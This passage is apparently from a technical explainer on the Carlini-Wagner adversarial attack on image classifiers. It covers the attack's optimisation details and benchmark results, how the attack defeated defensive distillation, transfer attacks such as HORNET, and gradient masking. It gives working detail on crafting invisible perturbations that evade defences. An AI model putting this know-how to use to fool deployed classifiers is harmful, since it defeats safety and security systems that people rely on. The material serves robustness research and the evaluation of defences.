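if rounding lost the label t, change single pixels until it returns
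```

The program leaves out the paper's random starting points and rounding. It can attack many images at once, with a separate c for each.

The network has to return logits, according to the instructions for Carlini's code, *nn robust attacks* (2016). If a user leaves the softmax in place, the attack minimises a difference of probabilities instead, which often fails. The companion program for the L0 norm, Carlini's *l0_attack.py* (2016), stops with an error if the network's outputs lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, as softmax outputs do.

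### The solver

Carlini and Wagner tried gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam. They report that all three found solutions of identical quality and that Adam converged much faster, but they give no figures. All three use only gradients, so the attack is first-order in practice.

Adam keeps two running averages for each entry of w, one of the gradient and one of its square. It divides the first by the square root of the second and multiplies the result by a learning rate, which is 0.01 in Carlini's program. An entry whose gradient stays constant therefore moves by about 0.01 per step, whether that gradient is large or small. Unlike L-BFGS, Adam does not estimate curvature, because the average of the squares measures how large the gradients have been, not how they change.

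At the first step, the averages contain only one gradient, so Adam divides each entry by its own magnitude and leaves just the sign. The first step is therefore a gradient-sign step in w, and c has almost no effect on its length. On a CIFAR-10 image with mid-grey pixels, this step changes each of the 3,072 values by about 0.005, for an L2 distortion of 0.28. This already exceeds the 0.17 that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed on average for the easiest target class. The distance term has no gradient at the original image, so it starts to pull the image back toward the original only after this first step.

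### Three ways to keep pixels valid

The L-BFGS attack used an optimiser with built-in support for the box constraint. Adam has no such support, so Carlini and Wagner compared the tanh variable with two other ways to enforce the constraint.

Projection takes an ordinary step in the pixels and then clips any value outside the box to the nearest limit. Carlini and Wagner warn that this can work poorly with momentum, because clipping changes the image that the optimiser's update produced.

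The other solution lets the pixels leave the box but clips the copy that goes into the network, so the penalty becomes f(min(max(x + δ, 0), 1)). A pixel at 1.3 then has the same effect on the network as a pixel at 1, and the penalty's gradient for that pixel is zero even if a value below 1 would reduce the penalty. If the distance term uses the unclipped change, it still pulls the pixel back toward its original value, but regardless of the effect on the label.

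The table gives the average distortions for the logit-margin objective on MNIST. Every combination succeeded on all instances.

| Target class | Tanh variable | Clipping inside the objective | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 1.94 | 2.18 | 1.95 |
| Random | 3.47 | 4.11 | 3.41 |
| Hardest | 6.03 | 7.50 | 5.89 |

Clipping inside the objective was clearly the worst. Projection did as well as tanh or slightly better, even though Carlini and Wagner ran it with Adam, which uses momentum. So the attack's small distortions do not depend on the tanh variable, which is a convenience. Tanh even hurt some of the weaker objectives. With the difference of probabilities as the objective, the attack reached 44% of random targets using tanh, 63% using clipping inside the objective and 74% using projection.

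These averages are probably squared distances. The square roots of the tanh column are 1.39, 1.86 and 2.46, close to the 1.36, 1.76 and 2.60 that Carlini and Wagner report for the finished attack on MNIST. If the averages are squared, clipping inside the objective would increase L2 distortion by about 9% for random targets instead of 18%. Cross-entropy's disadvantage in the comparison of objectives would also fall from 25% to about 12%.

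### Black and white pixels

The tanh variable also has a flat region. A small change in an entry of w changes the corresponding pixel x′ by 2x′(1 − x′) times as much. This factor is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel, 0.18 at a brightness of 0.1, and 0.02 at 0.01. It is zero for a pixel that is exactly black or white, which would also require an infinite w because tanh only approaches −1 and 1. Most pixels in an MNIST image are exactly black or white.

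Carlini and Wagner keep w finite for pixels of 0 and 1 by multiplying by slightly more than ½ in the formula for x′. Implementations usually shrink the pixel values instead. With pixels on a scale from −1 to 1, Carlini's program multiplies each one by 0.9999995 before applying the inverse of tanh. Two other implementations, *attack cw* and one by Huawei (2019), multiply by 0.999999.

In Carlini's program a black pixel therefore starts at a brightness of 0.00000025, where w is about −7.6. The image has hardly changed, but the factor is still only 0.0000005, a millionth of its value for mid-grey. Adam largely makes up for this because it rescales each entry separately. At 0.01 per step, w takes about 650 steps to reach −1.1, which corresponds to a brightness of 0.1. Plain gradient descent with the same learning rate would take around 100 million steps if the loss fell by 1 per unit of brightness.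 This is probably part of why Adam is faster on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner found that gradient descent reaches equally good solutions, but they do not state the learning rates they used.

Adam can't fully rescale very small gradients, because it adds a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, to the number it divides by. At the first trial value of c, 0.001, the gradient for a black pixel can be well below this constant, so the pixel barely changes. Larger values of c remove the problem.

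One of Carlini and Wagner's demonstrations shows that the flat region does not stop the attack. They started from a completely black image, which their network labelled "1", and for each of the other nine digits they found a change that made the network report that digit. None of the resulting images looked like the digit the network reported. An earlier L0 attack on the same task had produced recognisable shapes for 0, 2, 3 and 5.

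### A search over c

A linear example with two pixels shows how the program finds c. The original class leads the target by 2.5 logits, and raising the pixels by a and b reduces this lead by 3a + 4b. The vector (3, 4) has length 5, so the nearest point on the boundary is 2.5/5 = 0.5 away, at a = 0.3 and b = 0.4. The box constraint does not affect this example. By the formula for an exact penalty, the minimum lies on the boundary once c reaches 2 × 2.5/5² = 0.2. For a smaller c, it lies 2.5c from the original image.

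| Trial | c | Distance of the minimum | Remaining lead | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 2.49 | multiply by 10 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 2.38 | multiply by 10 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | multiply by 10 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | halve the range from 0.1 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0 | go lower |
| 6 | 0.325 | 0.5 | 0 | go lower |
| 7 | 0.2125 | 0.5 | 0 | go lower |
| 8 | 0.15625 | 0.391 | 0.55 | go higher |
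| 9 | 0.184375 | 0.461 | 0.20 | stop |

After nine trials, the threshold for c lies between 0.184375 and 0.2125. The fourth trial had already found the right distance, and the last five only narrowed the range for c.

The two classes tie at the exact minimum, so the program relies on steps that land just past the boundary. With c = 1, the objective falls at a rate of 4 per unit of distance just before the boundary and rises at a rate of 1 just after it. The steps therefore move the image back and forth across the boundary, and the program keeps the closest version that has the target label. The L0 program avoids ties by requiring a lead of 0.01.

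On a real network the later trials are more useful, because a c that is too high can lead to larger changes to the image. Carlini and Wagner found that in 70% of cases the smallest successful c gave a distance within 5% of the best for any c, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%. Choosing the smallest successful c therefore usually works well, and storing the best image across all trials avoids most of the few cases where it gives a much larger distance than necessary.

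The program counts a single crossing as a success, even if the image later settles on the side where the attack fails. An early overshoot can therefore make a c that is too small look sufficient, and the search then moves to even smaller values. A lower learning rate makes this less likely. According to a comment in the code, larger learning rates converge faster but produce less accurate results.

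No single value of c suits every image. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues ran the attack on MNIST and found that the best c ranged across images from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of 65,536. Adversarially trained networks often needed larger values.

### Random starting points and rounding

Gradient descent can end in a local minimum, so Carlini and Wagner also start it from several random points near the original image. They sample these points uniformly from a ball around the image whose radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. In 784 dimensions, about half of a ball's volume lies in the outermost 0.1% of its radius. Almost every starting point is therefore nearly as far from the image as the best example, but in a random direction, and random changes of this size rarely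 alter the label. The new starting points give the search different initial gradients. Carlini and Wagner do not report how much the extra runs reduced the distance.

The optimiser treats pixel brightness as continuous, but an image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner therefore round each value to the nearest level. If rounding spoils the attack, they search greedily among the valid images, changing one pixel value at a time. This search never failed, and their success rates account for the rounding.

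Rounding matters more when the changes are smaller. Carlini and Wagner's average distortion for the easiest target on MNIST, 1.36, corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 12 levels per pixel, so rounding makes little difference. On CIFAR-10, the equivalent figure of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.8 of a level. On ImageNet, their untargeted average of 0.32, spread evenly over 268,203 values, would change each by about 0.16 of a level, and rounding would erase the change completely. A rounded image at this distance can differ from a rounded original in at most about 6,700 values, or 2.5% of them, because each changed value must move by at least one level. Earlier work could mostly ignore the issue, since a gradient-sign step with ε = 0.1 moves each pixel by about 25 levels and rounding rarely affects whether it succeeds.

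### Results on undefended networks

Carlini and Wagner attacked the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the Inception v3 network labelled correctly. Their attack always succeeded. The table gives average L2 distortions. DeepFool accepts any wrong label, so its results are comparable only with the second column.

| Images | Easiest target or untargeted | DeepFool | Random target | Hardest target |
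|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 2.11 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 2.22 |

DeepFool's changes were 1.6 times as long as the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack's on MNIST, 5 times as long on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 times as long on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 network misclassified about a fifth of the unmodified images. Carlini and Wagner note that such images need no change in the easiest case, so the attack's average change for correctly classified images may be closer to 0.21.

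For ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner approximated the hardest target by trying 100 random classes out of 1,000. The hardest of these needed a distortion of 2.22, though the true figure across all classes could be higher. MNIST needed 2.60, even though its images have 342 times fewer values. Almost none of the changed MNIST digits were visibly different from the originals. One of the few exceptions was a 7 altered so that the network would label it as a 6.

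The comparison with DeepFool has been reproduced better on some of the three datasets than on others. Rony and colleagues repeated it with the same network architectures, but used the DeepFool code from the Foolbox library, whereas Carlini and Wagner had written their own. Rony and colleagues also tested a much deeper, undefended wide residual network on CIFAR-10. In the table, failed attacks count as very large distances in the medians and are excluded from the means.

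| Network | Carlini-Wagner, mean | DeepFool, mean | Carlini-Wagner, median | DeepFool, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.40 | 1.97 | 1.41 | 2.29 |
| Small CIFAR-10 network | 0.154 | 0.180 | 0.145 | 0.150 |
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | 0.134 | 0.509 | 0.127 | 0.424 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 0.469 | 0.380 | 0.398 | 0.266 |

On the small CIFAR-10 network, the two papers report similar figures for the Carlini-Wagner attack (0.17 and 0.154) but very different ones for DeepFool (0.85 and 0.180). Brendel and colleagues had measured a median of 0.13 for DeepFool on the same design. The fivefold gap in the original paper therefore probably comes from a weak DeepFool implementation, and the real gap on this network is small. On the wide residual network, the gap is almost fourfold even with the Foolbox version. This fits the finding of Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues that DeepFool's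 changes point in poor directions on residual networks.

On ImageNet the order is reversed. DeepFool failed on 1.5% of the images, but its median includes those failures, so they can't explain why it is lower. Carlini and Wagner's own figure of 0.32 is lower than both means. They may have obtained it by attacking many target classes and keeping the closest result. Rony and colleagues ran one untargeted attack, which follows the rival class with the highest logit, while DeepFool picks the class whose boundary seems nearest.

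On MNIST DeepFool has a different weakness. It found no adversarial example for about a quarter of the images within its 100 rounds.

### Implementations under a fixed budget

The choice of software can matter as much as the choice of attack. Cinà and colleagues allowed each implementation a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image and ran untargeted attacks on an undefended wide residual network for CIFAR-10. Their optimality score compares an attack's curve of robust accuracy against distortion with the best curve obtained by combining all the attacks. A score of 100 means the attack matched the smallest known distance on every image.

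| Library | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 96.0 | – |
| Foolbox | 95.8 | 67.2 |
| CleverHans | 95.5 | – |
| ART | 84.8 | 47.9 |
| TorchAttacks | 65.3 | – |

Three of the five Carlini-Wagner versions come within half a point of each other. ART computes the gradients of the two logits separately, although one backward pass through their difference would be enough. It used up its budget after 475 forward and 1,524 backward passes, so it had fewer steps to improve the image.

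The TorchAttacks version scored lower than Foolbox's DeepFool. *Torchattacks* (2020), the paper on the library, describes c as a setting that the user chooses and mentions no search over it. A fixed c would explain much of the low score, because the best value varies widely. The version also stopped after an average of 201 forward passes, a fifth of what AdvLib used, so too few steps are another possible cause. A researcher who tested a network with this version alone would have overestimated the distance to its nearest errors.

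### Run time

The comparison of objectives ran 10,000 Adam steps for each of 20 values of c, or 200,000 steps for every combination of image, target, objective and box method. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass. Carlini's program tries 9 values of c and needs up to 90,000 steps. Adam came within 5% of the optimum in the first 1,000 steps in 92% of cases, and Carlini and Wagner ran all 10,000 steps for each c only for completeness.

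Carlini and Wagner estimate that their L2 attack is typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 attacks. They decline to give exact times because they had parallelised only some of the attacks, and running hundreds of their L2 attacks at once on a graphics card had made them 10 to 100 times faster. No attack took more than a few minutes per image, which is fast enough for someone who wants to fool a classifier once but a serious obstacle to adversarial training.

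Rony and colleagues measured the time on a single graphics card, with 9 values of c and early stopping.

| Images | Gradients per image | Time for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 54,007 | 14 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 36,009 | 30 minutes |
| ImageNet | 21,309 | 35 hours |

An attacker can save time by fixing c, as Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) note in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, but this can make the attack much less effective. Rony and colleagues tried a fixed c with only 100 steps, after tuning c and the learning rate for each dataset. The average untargeted distortion rose from 1.40 to 1.59 on MNIST and from 0.47 to 0.99 on ImageNet. With the hardest target for each MNIST image, the attack succeeded 31.7% of the time, compared with 100% for the full version. Dividing the 100 steps among four values of c raised this to 69.9%, but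 the successful changes were about twice as large as those of the full attack.

### The L0 and L∞ versions

Carlini and Wagner's attacks for the other two norms work in rounds, each starting from the previous solution. The L0 norm has no useful gradient, so the L0 attack runs the L2 attack and multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient of f to estimate its contribution. It then permanently restores the pixel that contributes least to its original value, and repeats the process until the L2 attack fails on the remaining pixels. For the easiest target on MNIST, it changed 8.5 pixels on average, half as many as the best earlier attack. The L∞ norm has a gradient only for the pixel with the largest change, so ordinary gradient descent reduces one pixel's change while another's grows, and then the reverse. The L∞ attack therefore replaces the distance with a penalty on every change larger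 than a threshold τ, which starts at 1 and falls by 10% whenever all the changes are below it. Its average L∞ distortion for the easiest target on MNIST was 0.13, compared with 0.14 for the iterative gradient sign method. Both attacks start with a very small c and double it until they succeed.

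## Defensive distillation and how the attack defeated it

Carlini and Wagner used their attack to test defensive distillation, a training procedure that had seemed to stop nearly all attempts to find adversarial examples. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) had reported that the defense cut one attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10.

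### The four steps

Ordinary distillation compresses a large network by training a smaller one on the probabilities that the large one produces. Papernot and colleagues kept both networks the same size and trained them at a high temperature. The temperature T is a number by which the softmax divides the logits:

pᵢ = e^(Zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(Zⱼ/T)

A high temperature evens out the probabilities. The cat image with logits 4, 2 and 1 has probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 at temperature 1, but 0.339, 0.332 and 0.329 at temperature 100. The label stays the same because dividing all the logits by the same number preserves their order.

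The defence has four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the usual labels with the softmax at temperature T.
2. Run the teacher on every training image, still at temperature T, and keep its probabilities as soft labels.
3. Train a second network of the same design, the student, on the soft labels at temperature T.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the student to classify new images.

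Papernot and colleagues gave two reasons why this should help. First, a soft label carries more information than a hard one. For a badly written 7, it might give 0.6 to the digit 7 and 0.4 to the digit 1, and a student that learns such similarities should fit its training images less tightly. Second, for fixed logits, the gradient of each probability contains a factor of 1/T, so a high temperature makes the network less sensitive to its input. This factor disappears when the temperature returns to 1, but they argued that the student's weights would preserve the lower sensitivity. They called this an intuition that needed further formal analysis.

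### The evidence for the defence

Their tests used the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few pixels by a large amount. It uses gradients to rank the pixels by their effect on the target class, then changes the highest-ranked ones until the label flips or it has changed 112 values. The table shows how often it produced the target class in 900 attempts, with nine target classes for each of 100 images.

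| Training temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 50 | 1.45% | 6.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Distillation at temperature 1 made little difference, so the protection came with the higher temperatures. Accuracy on clean images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points at every temperature.

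Papernot and colleagues also estimated the smallest share of pixels that an attacker has to change. On MNIST, this estimate rose from 1.55% without distillation to 14.08% with it. But JSMA could change at most 112 pixels, or 14.29% of an MNIST image, so the higher figure mostly reflects that limit.

Papernot et al. left testing the defence against L-BFGS and gradient-sign attacks to future work, but expected it to help against these too. They also argued that it would not start an arms race, since they thought existing attacks were already close to optimal for any network and saw no clear way for an attacker who knew about the distillation to exploit it.

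### What the temperature does to the logits

The argument about sensitivity treats the logits as fixed, but they change during training. At temperature 100 the softmax divides the logits by 100, and training can cancel this by making them 100 times as large. Carlini and Wagner found roughly this increase on MNIST, where the L1 norm of the logits averaged 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on one distilled at temperature 100.

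Suppose the student gives the cat image logits of 400, 200 and 100. At temperature 100, its probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. At temperature 1, the probability of dog is about 10⁻⁸⁷, far below the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can store, which is about 10⁻⁴⁵. The computer therefore rounds both this probability and the gradient of the probabilities to zero, which is an extreme form of gradient saturation. The decision boundaries are still where they would be with logits of 4, 2 and 1.

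The original paper already contained signs of this. Papernot and colleagues computed in 32-bit precision. At temperature 100, the average gradient entry was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images without distillation. The smallest normal 32-bit floating-point number is about 10⁻³⁸, so most of these gradients were probably exactly zero. Papernot and colleagues took the reduction, by a factor of more than 10³⁰, as evidence of a smoother network.

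Their confidence figures fit the same explanation. On CIFAR-10 they averaged the probability of the predicted class, counting misclassified images as zero, and got 81.06% at temperature 20. The network's accuracy was 81.39%, so its average confidence in its correct answers must have been about 99.6%. They regarded the higher confidence as an improvement.

### Why the earlier attacks failed

The L-BFGS attack loses its gradient when the software rounds the target's probability to zero before taking the logarithm. Carlini and Wagner report that the optimiser then made no progress and stopped. L-BFGS worked again when they gave it the logit-margin objective, so neither the optimiser nor its use of curvature had caused the failure. They also suggest dividing the logits by T before the softmax, which likewise keeps the gradient from rounding to zero.

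Carlini and Wagner give the same explanation for DeepFool's failure, but it can apply only if DeepFool works with the probabilities. When DeepFool works with the logits, it divides each margin by the length of that margin's gradient. Making all the logits 100 times as large multiplies both by 100, so the step doesn't change.

JSMA has two versions, which fail against distilled networks for different reasons. Papernot and colleagues tested distilled networks with a version that uses gradients of the probabilities, and it failed because those gradients had rounded to zero. Carlini and Wagner learned about this version directly from Papernot and colleagues, since the originally published attack uses the logits.

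The logit version has usable gradients but a poor rule for choosing pixels. For each pair of pixels it adds up two effects:

α = the change in the target's logit
β = the total change in all the other logits

The attack considers only pairs with a positive α and a negative β, and picks the one with the largest −αβ. Every logit counts equally in β, even that of a class with no chance of being predicted. If a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15, the attack can reject it, although the increase of 15 doesn't affect the label.

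Carlini and Wagner write that the larger logits of a distilled network magnify this flaw. Larger logits alone can't do that, because multiplying every logit by 100 also multiplies α and β by 100, and the attack still picks the same pixels in the same order. Distillation must also have changed how the pixels affect the logits of unlikely classes relative to the other logits, but neither paper measures this.

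The fast gradient sign method fails at first because the sign of a zero gradient is zero, so no pixel changes. Dividing the logits by T, however, did not make this attack work. Carlini and Wagner write that distillation "still remains effective" against it and that they cannot explain why. A single gradient-sign step is a weak attack even on undefended networks, but this doesn't explain why distillation weakens it further.

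### A repaired saliency-map attack

Carlini and Wagner made three changes to JSMA in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (July 2016), the first of their two papers on distillation. They took gradients of the probabilities after dividing the logits by T, replaced the product −αβ with the difference α − β, and chose one pixel at a time instead of two.

On an MNIST network distilled at temperature 100, the repaired attack reached its target on 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average, which Carlini and Wagner give as 4.7% of the image. On an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. They caution that this comparison is not entirely fair because they had tuned their changes to the attack for distilled networks. They also confirmed that the attack worked on networks distilled at other temperatures between 1 and 100.

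Dividing the softmax inputs by T was probably the only change that mattered for the success of the attack, which had previously worked in fewer than 1% of attempts. Probabilities add up to 1, so when a pixel raises the target's probability, the others fall by the same total amount, and β equals −α. The old rule then maximises α² and the new one 2α, so both select the pixel with the largest effect on the target. Choosing single pixels mainly saved time, making the search 768 times more efficient by Carlini and Wagner's estimate.

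### The L2 attack on distilled networks

The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack works without this repair because its penalty uses the logits directly, so rounding in the softmax probabilities cannot make the penalty's gradient zero. Making the logits 100 times as large lowers the best value of the penalty constant c, but the search over c adjusts for this.

Carlini and Wagner distilled networks for both datasets at temperature 100, which had seemed to give the strongest defense. Their attack succeeded on every image. The table compares the attack's average L2 distortion on the distilled networks with its average on ordinary networks.

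| Target class | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 1.36 | 1.7 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Random | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Hardest | 2.60 | 2.9 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

Carlini and Wagner's L0 and L∞ attacks also always succeeded against defensive distillation. For random targets on MNIST, distillation raised the number of changed pixels from 16 to 19 and the L∞ distortion from 0.16 to 0.18.

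Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at distillation temperatures from 1 to 100. As in the original distillation study, JSMA's success rate fell rapidly as the temperature rose. But the average distance to the adversarial examples found by their L2 attack barely correlated with temperature (−0.05), so higher temperatures made JSMA fail more often without moving adversarial examples farther away.

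### What the larger distances mean

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds "almost no value". This seems right for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the distances grew by 80% or more. The L∞ distortion for random targets on CIFAR-10 also rose, from 0.013 to 0.023, although Carlini and Wagner describe the L∞ results as approximately equal.

All these distances are upper bounds, so an increase could mean that the boundaries are farther away or that the attack searches less well on distilled networks. An attack that uses neither gradients nor logits helps separate the two explanations, because saturation cannot affect it. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues uses only the predicted label. It starts from a very different image that already has a wrong label and takes random steps towards the original, keeping only those that leave the label wrong.

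They applied it to ordinary and distilled networks trained with the Carlini-Wagner code. With distillation, the median distance, converted to L2 distortion, rose from 1.68 to 1.81 on MNIST and from 0.13 to 0.20 on CIFAR-10, or by about 8% and 50%. The Carlini-Wagner results for the easiest target also show increases, but larger ones. The distilled CIFAR-10 network was therefore probably somewhat more robust, not just harder for one attack to search.

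It is less clear that distillation caused the increase in distance. Neither study reports how much the distance varies between networks that differ only in their random starting weights. On MNIST, the distance shows no trend with temperature, so the high temperature probably did not cause the increase. The soft labels or chance differences in training might have.

The gain is small compared with the original claim. A distortion of 0.20 on a CIFAR-10 image is a root-mean-square change of less than one of the 255 brightness steps per value, so an attacker can still find an invisible change for the typical image. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) introduces a faster attack that also uses only labels, and reports that distillation had no large effect on the number of queries the attack needed.

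### Confidence and transfer

An attacker can also defeat distillation without access to the distilled network, by making adversarial examples on an ordinary network and relying on them to transfer. Szegedy's group had found in 2013 that adversarial examples can fool other networks, and that more of them do so when the changes are larger. The attacker can get larger changes by raising the confidence κ in the Carlini-Wagner penalty. With κ = 20, for example, the penalty keeps falling until the target class's logit exceeds every other logit by at least 20. In a linear classifier, the required distance grows from m/‖w‖ to (m + κ)/‖w‖. In the cat and dog example, where m is 2 and ‖w‖ is 4, κ = 2 doubles the distance from 0.5 to 1.

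Carlini and Wagner first tested transfer between two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half of the training set. The success rate rose linearly with κ and levelled off near 100% at about κ = 20. When they distilled the second network at temperature 100, the examples still transferred, but success reached 100% only at κ = 40.

Distillation therefore made transfer harder without preventing it. It is difficult to judge how much harder, because Carlini and Wagner report how often the examples transferred but not how large the changes were. A higher κ requires a larger change, and a large enough change can fool almost any classifier. The experiment shows that the two kinds of network share many errors, but not that these errors are as close to the original image as the examples from the direct attack.

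The two values of κ are comparable because both refer to logits of an ordinary source network. The same κ can correspond to different distances on different networks. If the logits in the cat and dog example were 100 times as large, m would be 200 and ‖w‖ would be 400. The boundary would still be 0.5 away, but κ = 2 would add only 0.005 to that distance. An attacker who made examples on a distilled network with κ = 20 would therefore get images barely past that network's boundary, and might wrongly conclude that they don't transfer because the other network is robust.

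Carlini and Wagner recommend testing any new defence with the transfer test as well as a strong direct attack. A defence might block gradients so completely that every direct attack fails, but adversarial examples made on an unprotected network would still expose its errors. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) states more generally that an attacker can use transfer to evade any defence that only disrupts the search for adversarial examples and leaves the wrong predictions in place.

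### Small changes that transfer

Raising κ gives every image the same required lead, whether or not the target network needs it. A more recent method adjusts the size of the change separately for each image. Wu, Cinà and colleagues (2025), in *HORNET*, combine a fixed-budget attack on a network the attacker owns with a few queries to the target network:

1. Choose a small budget ε and run the attack on the attacker's own network.
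2. Show the result to the target network. If it does not fool the target, double ε and try again.
3. Once an example works, repeatedly halve the range between the largest budget that failed and the smallest that succeeded.
4. After up to 20 queries, keep the smallest change that fooled the target.

The first experiment measured how well ordinary minimal-distortion attacks transfer from an undefended CIFAR-10 network to four networks with different defences. An L∞ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack with default settings, which normally leave κ at zero, fooled the source network on every image but the four targets on only 0.4%, 1.6%, 5.2% and 0.0% of images. None of the five other minimal-distortion attacks exceeded 5.6% on any target.

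HORNET with PGD fooled the same four networks on 98.1% of images on average. Much of this improvement comes from the extra information HORNET gets by testing each image on the target up to 20 times, while the other attacks get a single try, and from its budget, which can grow until each pixel may take any value. Wu and colleagues also ran PGD with an older search that tries budgets up to 0.3 in steps of 0.02, and it succeeded on 75.15% of images on average.

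Attacks succeeded less often against two other defences: randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image, and a defence that tries to remove the perturbation before classifying the image. Under L2, HORNET with PGD fooled the first on 71.5% of images and the second on 57.3% when it used the single undefended source network. Using several source networks raised these rates to 90.5% and 80.6%.

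The reported sizes of the changes are harder to trust. For transfer to an adversarially trained network, Wu and colleagues give a median L∞ distortion of 0.005 for HORNET with PGD and 0.24 for the older search with the same attack. But the older search starts with small budgets, so if changes of 0.005 were enough for half of the images, it should have succeeded on most of those images with a budget of 0.02. HORNET's figure is also nearly the same as the 0.004 it needs on the undefended source network. The success rates are good evidence that transfer requires more than the minimal distortion, but these medians aren't reliable enough to show how much more.

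### The reply from distillation's authors

Papernot and McDaniel (2016) published a further test of their defence, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, in the same month as the first Carlini-Wagner paper, and did not mention the new attack. They ran the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.3 on all 10,000 MNIST test images. The method succeeded on 88.03% of them without distillation and on fewer than 1.5% with distillation at temperature 100.

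Saturation alone could produce this result. When the gradient rounds to zero, the method returns the original image. Most of the remaining successes may then be images that the network already misclassifies, since distilled MNIST networks have an error rate of about 1%. Carlini and Wagner cite this report for their statement that gradient sign fails even after division by T, but the report describes no such division. There is therefore little published evidence for this unexplained exception to their account.

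Papernot and McDaniel also co-wrote *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which classifies distillation as gradient masking. Its attack, which transfers examples from a substitute network, evaded distillation even though a direct gradient attack had failed.

Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted the criticism in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, writing that attackers can evade the defence through both transfer and optimisation attacks like Carlini and Wagner's. They explain that the optimisation attacks work because of gradient masking, meaning that distillation destroyed the gradients older attacks needed but did not reduce the network's errors.

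Their new version keeps the temperature at 1 throughout, which removes the cause of the inflated logits. It adds an outlier class, to which the student should assign suspicious images. The first network classifies each training image 20 times while dropout randomly switches off some of its neurons. The more its logits vary between these runs, the more uncertain it is. For an image x with uncertainty σ(x), the soft label is:

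outlier class: 0.9 · σ(x)/σ_max
correct class: 1 − 0.9 · σ(x)/σ_max

Here σ_max is the first network's largest uncertainty on any training image. An image with zero uncertainty keeps its ordinary label, while the most uncertain image gets a probability of 0.9 for the outlier class. Another term in the training loss is meant to protect against very small perturbations.

The new version reached 97.28% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 98.41% for an undefended network. It wrongly rejected fewer than 1% of clean images as outliers. Against single-step gradient attacks and JSMA, it either classified correctly or flagged as outliers a large fraction of the examples with an L2 distortion below 4. Above a distortion of 5, the changes began to alter the digit itself.

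An optimisation attack of the Carlini-Wagner type still succeeded when κ was between 2 and 2.5. Papernot and McDaniel call this range an evasion window. Lower-confidence examples were apparently too close to the correct digit's region, and higher-confidence ones were easier to flag as outliers.

They also checked for gradient masking by transferring examples from defended and undefended networks. If the defence only hid gradients, these examples should have fooled the defended network far more often than direct attacks did. The error rates were similar, which suggests that the new version masks gradients less than the original. But they describe the evaluation as preliminary, and it covers a single dataset on which even simple defences can look strong. An attacker who can choose κ would choose a value inside the window.

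## Gradient masking that the attack does not defeat by itself

Under defensive distillation, the gradient vanished only in the softmax, so the Carlini-Wagner attack recovered it by using the logits. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes several other ways a defence can make gradients useless while adversarial examples remain, and using the logits does not fix any of them.

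| Cause | Example | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated outputs | Distillation | Use logits instead of probabilities |
| Non-differentiable steps | Rounding pixels, JPEG compression | Use a differentiable stand-in on the backward pass |
| Randomness | Resizing each image at random | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| Very deep or iterated computation | Cleaning each image with an optimisation loop | Use a stand-in or change the variables |

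In a very deep computation, the gradient is a product of many factors. If each of 100 steps halves it, it shrinks by a factor of about 10³⁰, and if each step doubles it, it grows by the same factor.

### A layer that rounds pixels

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to black or white before passing the image to the network. By the chain rule, the gradient for a pixel is the gradient for its rounded value times the derivative of the rounding step. The logit margin keeps the first factor from vanishing, but the second is zero almost everywhere. The gradient of the distance term is also zero at the original image, so the Carlini-Wagner attack never leaves that image, whatever the value of c.

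For example, suppose two pixels have the values 0.3 and 0.2, and the original class leads the target by 2.5 − 3a − 4b, where a and b are the rounded values. Both pixels round to 0, so the lead is 2.5. Raising the first pixel just past 0.5 makes it round to 1 and changes the lead to −0.5, so an adversarial example is just over 0.2 away. But raising either pixel by 0.1 doesn't change the lead, so the gradient is zero and doesn't indicate which pixel to change.

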